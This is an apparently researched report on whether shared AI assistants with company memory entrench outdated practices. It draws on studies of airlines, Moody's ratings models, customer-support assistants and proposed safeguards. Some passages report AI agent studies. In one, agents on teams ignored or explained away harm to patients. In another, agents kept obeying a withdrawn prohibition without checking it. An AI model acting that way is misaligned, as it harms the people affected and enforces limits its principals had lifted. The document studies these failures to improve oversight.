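An assistant can also reduce disagreement by influencing what people write or think, even when nobody holds back an objection. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants, some of whom wrote with AI suggestions appearing in the text and others without. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing toward Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

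The effect can reach opinions as well as style. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a model that favored one side. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose model supported social media said it was good for society. People whose model criticized it were somewhat more likely to call it bad than those who wrote without a slanted model. The effect was small, and the models used in the study are now old.

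Small nudges to many people can add up to a loss of variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites an experiment in which people designed toys. Raters found ideas from people using ChatGPT more creative, but only 6 percent of those ideas were distinct from the others, compared with all the ideas people produced without it. It also cites a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyze their games. The players improved individually, but their opening moves became more alike. The same could happen to the purchasing team, with every buyer working faster and nobody trying anything new.

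The participants in these studies worked or played individually, and they were influenced by a general-purpose model or by a slant that researchers had chosen. An assistant that draws on a company's own records might instead steer people toward the way the company has done things before.

The effect of an AI's help also depends on whether it asks questions or makes suggestions. In the experiments in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked them questions. The model's suggestions narrowed the range of ideas in one task but not when people were inventing products, perhaps because they had to start from a real need. A buyer whose assistant asks what could go wrong with an order has to think about that order, but she could send the controller a note the assistant had written without doing so.

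## Field studies of learning systems in real organizations

Entrenchment develops over years, while most experiments on AI and dissent lasted minutes or weeks. Field studies cover longer periods and real consequences, but the long ones mostly predate AI assistants, and the ones about AI mostly follow people who work alone. None follows a shared assistant while a company's practices go out of date. They can still show how organizations get stuck without AI, which is the baseline for any claim about an assistant's effect. They can also show what happened when companies relied on systems that learned from their records.

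### Persistence after success

In 1978 the US government stopped controlling which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Two years later it lifted similar restrictions on trucking. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) used these two sudden changes to test whether companies that had done well under the old rules were slower to abandon their strategies.

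Researchers followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies for five years before and five years after deregulation. They counted a company as successful if its return on sales was higher than was typical for its industry. They measured persistence by how little seven indicators of the company's strategy varied after deregulation. These indicators included an airline's marketing expenses per mile and the average length of a trucking company's hauls.

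In both industries, the more successful companies persisted more. Audia and colleagues controlled for company size, range of business and changes of chief executive, and found that each additional standard deviation of past success was associated with 0.83 standard deviations more persistence among airlines and 0.24 among truckers. The performance of airlines that persisted more also fell much further. Among truckers, the link between persistence and decline was weak and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

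The link between persistence and decline may be partly arithmetic, because a company far above its industry's average has further to fall, and the analysis of the decline did not control for past success. The same study included an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Each of 168 business students ran a simulated mobile-phone company for 13 rounds. Audia and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group better tips at the start, which helped them do better in the early rounds. After the eighth round, the government in the simulation opened the regions to outside competition, and growth slowed. Increasing advertising and expanding the sales force had worked until then but no longer did.

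The students who had been more successful kept increasing both for longer, and those who persisted lost more profit. Most students noticed that the government had changed the rules, but those who noticed were not measurably more or less likely to persist. Students could also buy reports from industry executives. The more successful students bought about as many reports as the others, but fewer from executives who had criticized the company's founder.

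The successful students may also have persisted because they trusted the tips. The tips described the strategies that would work, so these students had received more detailed advice in favor of the old strategy. That possibility makes the experiment more relevant to an assistant, which also gives people detailed advice based on what used to work.

*The Red Queen, Success Bias, and Organizational Inertia* argues that firms that have survived a lot of competition are especially inclined to change, because their managers overestimate how well the firm can do it. Such firms move in new directions and then fail. An assistant that slowed these changes would help them.

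A company can also respond to a change while keeping an assumption that the change undermines, as Polaroid did with digital photography. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) is an in-depth case study of its response. Polaroid had dominated instant photography, and its sales had grown by 23 percent a year from the late 1940s to the late 1970s, according to Davies's lecture slides, *Technology & Strategy*. Its managers believed that cameras were like razors and film was like the blades, so the profit was in the film. A digital camera needs no film, so anyone who held that belief would see a product without its source of profit. Davies presents Polaroid as a company that saw the disruption coming and responded to it, but was held back by its managers' beliefs.

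*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) used internal documents to examine half a century of Kodak's decisions and found little evidence of inertia, although the company is often described in the same way as Polaroid, its smaller rival. Kodak invested heavily in research, sold several digital products, bought promising imaging firms and, from the 1980s, gave digital technology its own business units. A company's failure alone therefore doesn't prove that it was stuck or that it ignored a better practice.

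### How Moody's kept its assumptions while changing its model

Moody's, the credit rating agency, is the most detailed case of a company that got stuck while regularly revising an algorithm. *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia* (Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser, 2023) reconstructs how Moody's rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. To create such a security, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors slices of the repayments, called tranches. Investors in the safest tranche get paid first. Investors relied on agencies such as Moody's to judge how safe each tranche was.

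Rating a deal was a routine that involved people inside and outside Moody's. The bank sent a spreadsheet describing every loan in the pool. An analyst ran it through Moody's model, which estimated how much money the pool would lose and how large a cushion a tranche needed to earn the top rating, AAA. The analyst discussed the deal with the bank and recommended a rating to a committee, which could adjust the model's figures before it voted. The analyst then ran an updated spreadsheet through the model to check that the loans hadn't changed. Moody's published the rating and monitored how the security performed.

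Meanwhile, in 1999 Congress repealed the law that had kept commercial and investment banks out of each other's business, and investment banks moved into mortgages. Low interest rates and new ways of repackaging risky loans helped increase subprime lending, which is lending to people with weak credit.

| | Before 2000 | 2004 to 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the subprime market | $70 billion | $520 billion (2004) |
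| Share of subprime loans turned into securities | 40% | 66% |
| Mortgages with little or no proof of income or assets | Under 2% | 27% |
| Securities that ran into trouble | 12 (1999) | 1,504 (by 2007) |

Moody's 1996 model had relied on loan data from 1987 to 1992. In 2003 the company responded with a more sophisticated model, M3, which drew on more than 500,000 newer loans and simulated each pool's performance in 1,250 possible economies. It began marketing a version for subprime loans in 2006, and its staff entered new economic data every quarter. Yet in July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities that were only a year old. Three months later it downgraded another 2,506 tranches, worth $33.4 billion. By mid-2008, according to Omidvar and colleagues, it had downgraded 83 percent of its AAA-rated mortgage-backed tranches.

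Omidvar and colleagues call this dynamic inertia because the company kept making changes that left its basic assumptions intact. They describe four ways this happened.

Moody's adjusted the numbers in its model but kept the theory behind them, an approach called bounded retheorization. For example, it estimated losses on subprime loans partly from the record of safer loans. It also kept linking defaults to house prices in individual states, because house prices had not historically fallen nationwide. A senior executive later testified that years of success may have led managers to "merely fine-tune the existing system".

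The definition of a subprime loan was part of the problem. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-sponsored mortgage companies, counted a loan as subprime only if it came from a specialist lender or a lender's subprime division. As a result, rating analyses treated about 12 million subprime loans as safe. The US government commission that investigated the crisis reported that correcting this would have raised the predicted rate of late payment by 86 percent.

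Old assumptions also remained in the data, a process that Omidvar and colleagues call sedimentation. Moody's had decided that better technology made lenders' information reliable and their loans similar. It kept that view even as lenders asked borrowers for less proof of income, and it kept relying on credit scores after people had learned to manipulate them. One member of a senior credit committee said the group never discussed the falling quality of the loans.

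The simulations made the company more confident without making the forecasts much more realistic. Each simulated economy started from recent history, and each later step depended on the one before, so a long calm period produced mostly calm futures. A much simpler model than M3 shows why running more scenarios doesn't solve this. Suppose house prices rise by an average of 1 percent a quarter, with independent random variation and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Over three years, prices would rise by about 12 percent on average, and in the worst of 1,250 simulations they would typically be roughly flat. A Moody's manager later said that prices fell by 38 percent nationwide in the crisis.

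Finally, nobody at Moody's was responsible for the whole model, a problem Omidvar and colleagues call specialized compartmentalization. Mathematicians built the simulation, which few of their colleagues understood. Where data on subprime loans were missing, analysts set the model's parameters by judgment and changed them if the predicted losses looked too low. In 2006 one of the model's developers warned that leaving the simulation unrepaired would cause growing inconsistencies. In 2007 he warned in an email that the company was getting closer to "building models that ape analysts' expectations". Some people at Moody's disagreed with how the company worked, but their objections didn't lead it to rethink the model.

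The committees also overruled the model, sometimes in the wrong direction. On one deal for Citigroup, M3 Subprime calculated that the deal needed a larger cushion than the committee had agreed on. Moody's downgraded many of Citigroup's tranches less than a year later. Human judgment did not reliably prevent bad routines, because the committee members shared many of the assumptions built into the model.

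The evidence is unusually rich because it includes internal emails and interviews with 19 current or former employees, and most witnesses testified under oath. But Omidvar and colleagues chose Moody's because it was an extreme failure, and the witnesses' explanations of their decisions came after the crash. The study also doesn't compare Moody's with an agency that used a similar model and adapted well. Moody's earned fees from the banks whose securities it rated, which gave it a reason to leave generous assumptions alone even if someone had questioned them. The case shows how repeated adjustment can hide an outdated assumption, but not how often this happens or how much of the failure it explains.

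### Would an assistant that updates itself do better?

M3's structure changed only when people at Moody's rebuilt it. An adaptive assistant can take in new records every day, so it could have detected earlier that lenders were asking for less documentation. But new information is not enough if the system still applies an old theory to it, as M3 did with the economic data that Moody's updated every quarter. The purchasing assistant could likewise take in every new order without reassessing the approval.

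Until the end of 2006, the rating committees' main method was benchmarking, which resembles an adaptive assistant more closely than M3 does. An analyst looked up earlier pools from the same lender, compared their summary figures with the new pool's, and recommended a rating, much as some assistants retrieve similar past cases. This worked while each lender's pools stayed alike, but as loans became more complex, a new pool's summary figures could resemble those of earlier pools even though the risks had changed.

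The mistake at Moody's eventually became obvious because borrowers stopped paying. An unnecessary approval causes no such visible failure, so the purchasing assistant can keep updating itself for years without any sign that something is wrong.

Investigators could ask the people who built M3 why they made their choices, but a rule that an assistant inferred from several hundred orders may have no author to question. However, a company that keeps good logs could rerun the assistant on altered cases, which nobody could do with a Moody's committee meeting. For example, it could give the assistant orders that the purchasing software has already checked against the budget and see whether the assistant still asks for approval.

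### An assistant that spread better practices

The strongest evidence that a learning assistant can improve an organization's habits comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 human support agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents answered technical questions from small-business owners by chat, and a typical conversation took about 40 minutes.

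The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agents were free to ignore. Its maker had trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the company's past conversations, labeled with details such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave extra weight to conversations by the best performers. The assistant therefore learned what had worked, especially for skilled agents, rather than what most agents did.

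The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how each agent's work changed after getting the assistant with the work of agents who didn't have it yet in the same months. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomized experiment. But the results were similar when the researchers used the date each team first got access instead of each agent's own date, and in a small pilot with a randomly chosen group.

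| Agents | Change in problems solved per hour | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.30 (15%) | No clear change |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36%) | Better |
| Most skilled fifth | No clear change | Slightly worse |
| Less than a month in the job | +0.7 | Better |
| More than a year in the job | No clear change | Slightly worse |

Agents who had used the assistant for their first two months performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Changes in the agents' chat messages may explain why. After the assistant arrived, less skilled agents changed their writing more than the best agents did, and the two groups' messages became more alike. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, because the mix of customer problems could also have changed.

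This is close to the opposite of entrenchment, because the assistant helped the less skilled agents pick up their colleagues' better habits. It also learned mainly from the people getting the best results, a condition from March's model that the purchasing assistant does not meet.

The agents also seem to have learned from the assistant. When technical faults cut off its suggestions, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than they did before they got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer, and appeared only among those who had followed its advice closely from the start. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they are evidence against the assumption in some models that people never build skill through work done with AI.

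The company's product and its customers' questions were fairly stable, so the study didn't test whether the assistant would have stopped suggesting an outdated answer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, an assistant could hold back learning by promoting old practices from its training data, but they add that it might also keep up with changes better than people do. GPT-3 is also far less capable than the models that companies used in late 2026.

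*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, randomly gave some of its support agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents with the assistant worked faster and got better ratings on average, and the weakest agents gained most. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. A company that judged the assistant only by customer ratings would have missed that agents were not solving more problems for good.

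Among the top fifth of Alibaba's agents, ratings fell and more customers came back. This was probably because the agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant in one, they spent longer away from that customer and replied more slowly. A decline among experts may therefore result from such interruptions rather than from an assistant teaching them inferior practices.

### If the best agents follow the assistant

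The software company's assistant depended on good agents continuing to find better answers. Yet agents at every skill level chose to follow its suggestions more often over time. The best agents increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly. Agents could earn bonuses for speed and for solving problems, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that a top agent may see little point in writing an excellent reply when an adequate one is already on the screen.

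If they kept doing this, the assistant could use up its source of new practices. Suppose the best agents send 10,000 replies a month, and one in 500 of the replies they write themselves contains a better way to solve a problem. Without an assistant, they find 20 improvements a month, but each reaches only a tenth of the staff, so together they are worth as much as two that reach everybody.

The company could add an assistant that recognizes every improvement and passes it on to everyone. If the best agents accept its suggestions for 40 percent of their replies, they find only 12 improvements, but all 12 reach the whole staff, so the company gains six times as much as it did without the assistant. If they accept 90 percent, they find two, and the advantage is gone. Above 90 percent, the company learns less than it did without the assistant, although a new employee would still find the assistant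 very helpful.

The example assumes that the assistant recognizes every good idea, which real systems won't do. Good ideas could also become harder to recognize as more people follow the assistant's suggestions. If the best agents mostly send text that the assistant wrote, giving extra weight to their conversations means training the assistant on its own work. This feedback loop would resemble the one in the purchasing records, but it would start from good practices and might take longer to cause harm.

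Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of such a decline during their study. Agents who got a later version of the assistant improved about as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one. The average agent followed only 38 percent of the suggestions, and the system made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, so agents had to work out unusual problems themselves. The long-run danger is a reasonable inference from how the system learns, but nobody has observed it there.

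Skilled workers might also withhold knowledge deliberately. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that assistants turn skilled employees' knowledge into the organization's property, which gives those employees a reason not to share it. But when work is organized around the assistant, withholding knowledge may mean giving up the tool. This is an argument, not a measurement of what workers do. In the purchasing case, a buyer who has found a quicker way to get quotes might keep it out of the shared channel to preserve her advantage. The assistant would then learn only the slower method, even if she had no objection to anyone else's routine.

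### Traders who learn with a machine, and teams that stop learning together

People and a learning system can also improve each other. In *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Koppe and colleagues (2021) studied human traders at the asset manager Allianz Global Investors who worked alongside a reinforcement learning system, which also traded and learned from the results of its actions. Digital records of their trading suggested that learning in both directions could raise performance, apparently because each side's progress helped the other.

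This real-world case supports the optimistic result of Sturm's earlier simulation, in which independent machine learning kept an organization from running out of new ideas. But it is a single exploratory case, and trading is an unusually favorable setting because prices show fairly soon whether a decision paid off. The system also learned from those results as well as from people. An assistant that only reads old purchase orders lacks both advantages.

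A simulation from the University of Texas at Austin had more pessimistic results for teams. Figge, Anderson and Lewis built on earlier work with software engineering teams to model how the knowledge of individuals, a team and an AI system affect each other over five years. According to *AI*, an article from the university's McCombs business school, productivity under typical settings rose to 12.5 times its starting level but began to fall after six months. Three years later it had dropped to three times the starting level. In the simulation, AI had made people so specialized in their own jobs that they understood less and less of their colleagues' work.

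Those figures come from a model, so they don't show that any real team lost three-quarters of its productivity. In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Anderson says he and his colleagues have also interviewed people from junior developers to heads of technology. He says teams can also lose knowledge when AI takes over tasks that people used to learn from together. If the purchasing assistant writes the note to the controller and the controller's assistant summarizes it, the buyer and the controller may stop having the conversation in which one of them would have asked why the approval still exists.

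Anderson also argues that organizations with less experienced workers should rely on AI less, because novices can't spot the problems it leaves for later. The customer-support results, where novices gained most, seem to conflict with this, but they come from a different kind of work. Support agents at both companies worked alone, and one agent's work didn't directly affect another's. Software developers build on each other's code, so a shortcut that saves one developer an hour can create a week of work for someone else the following year.

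This difference limits what the customer-support studies can show about routines. A routine involves several people, while those studies mostly measured skills that one person uses alone. A support agent who adopts a better way to diagnose a problem benefits immediately, but a buyer who is the only one to stop sending orders to the controller may get into trouble, even if the company would be better off once everybody stopped. An assistant could be very good at spreading individual skills without changing a practice that people have to change together.

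### The missing long-term study

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that followed an assistant with organizational memory for longer than a month. The closest match, *CHOIR* (2025), describes a chatbot that maintained shared knowledge in the Slack workspaces of four university research labs, including the researchers' own. The study examined how lab members used and experienced the system, and *CHOIR* acknowledges that this kind of deployment can't establish cause and effect. A month is also too short for most practices to become outdated, and a research lab has fewer departments and formal approvals than a manufacturer.

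The gap exists partly because some of the products with shared memory only became widely available in 2026, so nobody could yet have followed them for several years. A company would also have to let researchers see its internal messages, its assistant's memory and its mistakes. Over a five-year study, the company would probably replace the model several times, making it hard to tell what had caused any change.

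Surveys of AI use are much quicker than field studies, but they measure how many people use AI rather than what kind of system they use. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-minute US survey that asks roughly 5,000 people each quarter about their work and has included questions on generative AI since August 2024. Two employees who both answer "every day" might use completely different systems, one that remembers the whole company's habits and one that remembers nothing.

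MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning to Manage Uncertainty, With AI* surveyed companies, with five questions on how well they learn and four on learning with AI. The questions covered how companies capture, combine and spread knowledge. Companies that scored well also reported getting better financial results and managing uncertainty better. But companies that already learn well may simply be better at adopting AI.

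Asking companies whether they are stuck can also fail because they may not know. The manufacturer could truthfully say that its assistant captures knowledge from past orders and spreads it to every buyer. It would get a high score for learning, even though part of what the assistant spreads is a useless approval step. If the managers believe that this step prevents overspending, they won't report it as outdated. They also can't report objections that buyers have kept to themselves.

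A more informative study would combine the designs used for support agents and deregulated airlines. A company with many departments could introduce the assistant in a random order, and researchers would record how each department worked before and after. When a change such as new purchasing software made an old practice unnecessary, they would measure how long each department took to drop it. If departments with the assistant took 20 weeks and the others took 10, that would be evidence of entrenchment, provided that dropping the practice saved time or money. To find out whether the assistant had also overridden anyone, the researchers would need to ask employees privately before the change what they wanted, then check what the assistant did with their orders.

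## Protections for organizations and the evidence for each

Companies are already buying these assistants, so they have to choose protections before anyone has run a long-term study. Simulations or tests on AI agents support some protections. Others, including most of those for dissenting members, rest on analogies or are only proposals. None of the evidence comes from a company that added a protection to a shared assistant and then tracked its routines for several years.

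### Expiry dates

Many stored rules stay in effect because nobody decides whether to keep them. If a rule has an expiry date, the assistant stops applying it after, say, twelve months unless somebody renews it. The main drawbacks are the time spent on renewals and the risk that a useful rule lapses while the person responsible is on vacation.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) supports expiry with a simulation of an organization that chose among three methods of working in each of 48 rounds, based on samples of their results. When nothing changed, an organization that kept all its past results earned 0.480 units of value per task, and one that used only the current round's results earned 0.452. In other runs, the worst method became the best halfway through. The organization that kept everything again earned 0.480, because its old results still favored the old method, while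 the one that used only current results earned 0.583. An organization that kept results from the last eight rounds earned 0.576 overall and did best in the final rounds.

On these figures, forgetting everything each round loses 0.028 if nothing changes and gains 0.103 if the ranking changes. Forgetting is therefore better on average when the chance of a ranking change is above about one in five.

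However, Wang's organization got fresh results on all three methods, while the purchasing team gets them on only one. Even if its assistant discarded every order more than three months old, almost all the newer ones would still be approvals. An expiry date on past cases therefore does little unless the team also tries another method. An expiry date on the rule itself at least forces someone to decide whether to renew it.

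When the company changes a rule, the old version has to be removed from the store the assistant searches. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. An ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53 percent of questions. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5 percent of the time but usually left the old one in the results. The assistant reads more than the first result, so the old version can still affect its answer. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the results after it. When the entries showed no dates, one language model scored 29.5 percentage points higher with the store that had replaced old versions, and another scored 65.6 points higher.

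To replace an old statement with a new one, the software has to recognize that both are about the same thing. Matching exact names put the current fact first 97.2 percent of the time when every statement used the full name, but only 16.9 percent when later statements used short forms. Office language varies at least as much, since "the controller's approval", "finance sign-off" and "Dana's OK" may all refer to the same step. A company could give each rule a number and cite that number whenever the rule changes.

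Overwriting a rule also erases its history. Some systems keep the old version and mark it as invalid, which works only if the search takes the mark into account. Murshed found that Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marks outdated entries but ignores those marks in its default search. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) describes agents that never overwrite a lesson. They save each new observation as another version and treat every version as advice they may reject. On one data-collection task, a weaker model given a stronger model's lessons came much closer to the stronger model's results, at about half the cost. Those experiments tested whether lessons build up and transfer, not whether agents drop outdated ones.

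### Named owners

Somebody has to respond to an expiry date. The best evidence on named responsibility comes from AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

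With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other Claude models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent or the team's work on another task.

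The table shows how much better other arrangements did on the sepsis task than an ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column gives the difference that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Difference left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
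|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Agents in ordinary teams tested the whole program less often. When they noticed a problem outside their part, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, largely solved this. The written specification seems to have worked by making each agent's decisions more cautious. Combining the two was most reliable on both programming tasks, but it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

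Weaker forms of responsibility did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety. In other runs, they required programmers to report concerns to the manager, or had agents review each other's work. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task.

For a stored routine, this suggests naming one person who can test the whole process and change any part of it, including parts that belong to another department. This is only an analogy, since the agents all ran on Claude models and knew what danger to look for. The safety lead also shifted the compromise toward catching more cases, which cost more money. An owner whose only task was to prevent overspending would have little reason to remove the controller's approval, so the owner also has to be responsible for the two-day delay it causes. The company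 should attach ownership to a post so that someone can still change the rule after its owner retires.

### Reasons and accumulated prohibitions

If the company records why it adopted a rule, someone can later check whether the reason still holds. For the approval, the recorded reason might be that two departments had overspent and the software at the time couldn't prevent it. Writing the record takes a few minutes, but it helps only if someone reads it.

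AI agents often don't check whether a remembered rule still applies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave each agent six one-line memories and let it look up the sources of two before making a decision. According to one memory, a discount had hurt customer retention and the company must not use it again. A later record had withdrawn that prohibition, which an agent would have seen if it had looked up the source. In the main experiment, agents looked it up only 20 percent of the time, and 77 percent of their decisions followed the outdated prohibition. When the memory contained no prohibition, they looked up its source 67 percent of the time. A firm prohibition seems to make agents less likely to check its source.

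Making the agents see the source raised the number of decisions that agreed with the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150, but the researcher had to know which source mattered. In a later experiment, where three of the memories stated limits, a general instruction to prioritize checking any memory that limits an action the agent is considering worked about as well. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference. Ten further models also made far more decisions that were up to date when they saw the source.

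The experiment made the correction easy to find, because anyone who opened the old source also saw the new record. At the manufacturer, nobody wrote a record withdrawing the approval when the new software arrived. An assistant that looked up the reason would learn about the overspending but would still have to work out that the software now prevents it.

Prohibitions may also accumulate. In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that companies often respond to an incident by adding a prohibition, such as "do not do that again", without asking what their original rule had missed. In one of their examples, customer-support staff must show empathy before they discuss a solution, but a customer who wants to know the amount of a refund gets angrier with each sympathetic remark. The company could add a rule against too much empathy, but the next employee would then have two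 conflicting instructions. Li and Zhao would instead record the case where the rule worked and the case where it failed, then look for the difference between them. In this example, the difference is what the customer needs, so the useful instruction is to find that out first.

The same method would help the buyer whose supplier sent inflated invoices. The company could store "the controller checks every order from this supplier", which would stay in force for years. If it instead stored "the controller checks orders from any supplier whose recent invoices didn't match its orders", the checks would end once this supplier's invoices were right again, and the rule would also cover other suppliers with the same problem.

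Li and Zhao draw on older studies of how people work, but they don't count how often companies store incidents as prohibitions, and they haven't tested their alternative. They propose an experiment in which people or AI systems get either a plain rule or the same rule with its known failures, then handle borderline cases. They concede that experts may disagree about which difference mattered. Blunt prohibitions are easy for everyone to understand. But if agents rarely check prohibitions, as Nakayashiki found, a company that adds one after every incident will accumulate many rules that neither people nor software reconsider.

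### Review after an outside change

Circumstances can change between annual reviews, so a company can also list what each rule depends on and review the rule when any of those things changes. For example, if a purchase needs approval because the purchasing software can't block overspending, replacing the software would trigger a review. The company would have to keep the list up to date and deal with false alarms.

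The evidence for this is indirect. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks related memories whenever new information arrives, and it greatly improved a weak model's answers about outdated facts. But they left changes that cascade through several steps for future research. The purchasing case involves such a change, because new software makes overspending impossible, which removes the need for the approval and, in turn, for the covering note.

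A notification alone may not be enough. In the simulated mobile-phone companies described earlier, students who noticed that the rules had changed were not measurably quicker to abandon their old strategy. A review should therefore end with a decision to keep, change or drop the rule, and with the name of whoever made that decision.

### Yahoo's library of skills

A company that writes its practices into skill files might worry that employees will all follow them and stop looking for better ones. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) addresses this worry with experience from Yahoo, where Bakal's team wrote 87 skills for AI coding assistants, covering tasks such as deploying a service and meeting security requirements. In a survey, 40 active users reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Half of them had also received a more capable AI model around the same time, so the skills may not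 account for all of the time saved.

Bakal argues that such a library of skills leaves room for exploration. The assistant falls back on its general knowledge where no skill exists, it gets more freedom when an action carries little risk, and engineers can turn what they discover into new skills.

These arguments are reasonable, but they mostly leave out the case that matters for entrenchment, where the assistant has a skill that is worse than an alternative. An assistant that explores only where it has no skill will never try skipping the controller's approval, because it already has a skill that covers that step. In Rodan's version of March's simulation, letting members experiment only where the organization had no position brought slight gains at best. Greater freedom for low-risk actions helps only if the assistant may also depart from its existing skills.

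New skills could correct old ones, but at Yahoo most contributions came from the team that maintained the library, because other engineers had trouble getting the necessary access. Users filed 26 reports of missing or faulty skills in the first 57 days, and the team dealt with all of them. But people file such reports when a skill gives an incorrect or incomplete result, so an unnecessary step that works as intended would not prompt one.

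Bakal acknowledges that a company with a skill for nearly everything may fall into a competency trap, and that the right amount of coverage is unknown. Bakal also recommends that the people who use the skills maintain them, so that the files don't drift from actual practice. This helps keep the files up to date, but it doesn't protect against a practice that is itself outdated.

Yahoo's engineers installed the library once and often kept an old copy until they noticed an update. The team had no automatic check, so it couldn't tell how many people were using outdated skills. A company that corrects its main copy may still have the old rule running on hundreds of computers.

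### A share of work without the stored practice

The most direct way to find out whether a practice still helps is to do some of the work without it. Suppose a team does a task 200 times a month and succeeds 80 percent of the time using the stored practice. The team randomly assigns 5 percent of the tasks, or 10 a month, to an alternative. If the alternative takes half an hour longer per task, the test adds five hours of work a month. If its success rate is 10 percentage points lower, the team also has an average of one extra failure a month.

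Now suppose the alternative really succeeds 90 percent of the time. The number of trial tasks the team needs to detect this is approximately

n = [1.96√(p(1 − p)(1 + 1/k)) + 0.84√(p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)/k)]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.90, k is the number of ordinary tasks for each trial task (19), and p is the overall success rate (0.805). The value 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the team would miss a real improvement of this size one time in five. The answer is 113 trial tasks, which takes a little over eleven months. If the success rates were 50 and 60 percent, the team would need 205 tasks and more than twenty months.

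A larger share gives an answer much sooner. In the table, the third column applies if the alternative is 10 points worse than the stored practice, and the last applies if it is 10 points better.

| Share of tasks in the trial | Months needed | Extra failures during the trial if it is worse | Successes missed during the trial if it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.3 | 11 | 215 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 12 | 107 |
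| 20% | 3.3 | 13 | 53 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 20 | 20 |

A team with one promising alternative should run a short, large trial. Permanently using alternatives for 5 percent of its work is more useful when nobody knows which practice will go out of date next, because this keeps producing results that the assistant's records would otherwise lack. If the team tries two alternatives at once, each takes about twice as long to test.

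The comparison is complicated because people need practice with a new method before it shows its full benefit. In the earlier example of yearly supplier contracts, the new method needed six uses to overtake the old one. If ten buyers each did one trial task a month, they would take six months to get there. It would be better to give all the trial tasks to two buyers and compare each buyer's results under both methods.

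The controller's approval needs a different test, because skipping it saves two days immediately, but the approval may prevent a rare, expensive mistake. The team could let the trial orders through immediately and have the controller read them afterwards to learn what he would have caught. Li and Zhao use a formula to decide how far to trust a run of uneventful cases, and it applies here. After T orders without a problem, the team can be 95 percent confident that problems occur in no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/T) of orders. After 113 such orders, that limit is 2.6 percent, which could still mean five bad orders a month if the company dropped the approval entirely. A company shouldn't test a step this way if a single failure could injure someone or break the law.

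No company in this evidence has tried reserving a permanent share for exploration with an adaptive assistant. The support comes from March's theory and from simulations, which also show that exploration can use more value than it adds. Wang simulated organizations that kept spending resources to compare different ways of reviewing work. In one setting they made fewer errors than an organization with a fixed method (1.8 against 3.5 percent), but ended up with slightly less value after subtracting the resources spent on comparisons. The same happened in most of the other settings. In the remaining one, human reviewers were more accurate, and the comparisons were well worth the resources.

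### Visible memory and personal exceptions

A member can't object to a rule if she doesn't know the assistant is applying it. Visible memory would let the buyer see the entry that sends her orders to the controller, and contestable memory would let her mark it as disputed. In the scheduling test described earlier, an assistant listed Rupert as attending a meeting at a time he had ruled out, an error he could correct only if he could see the record.

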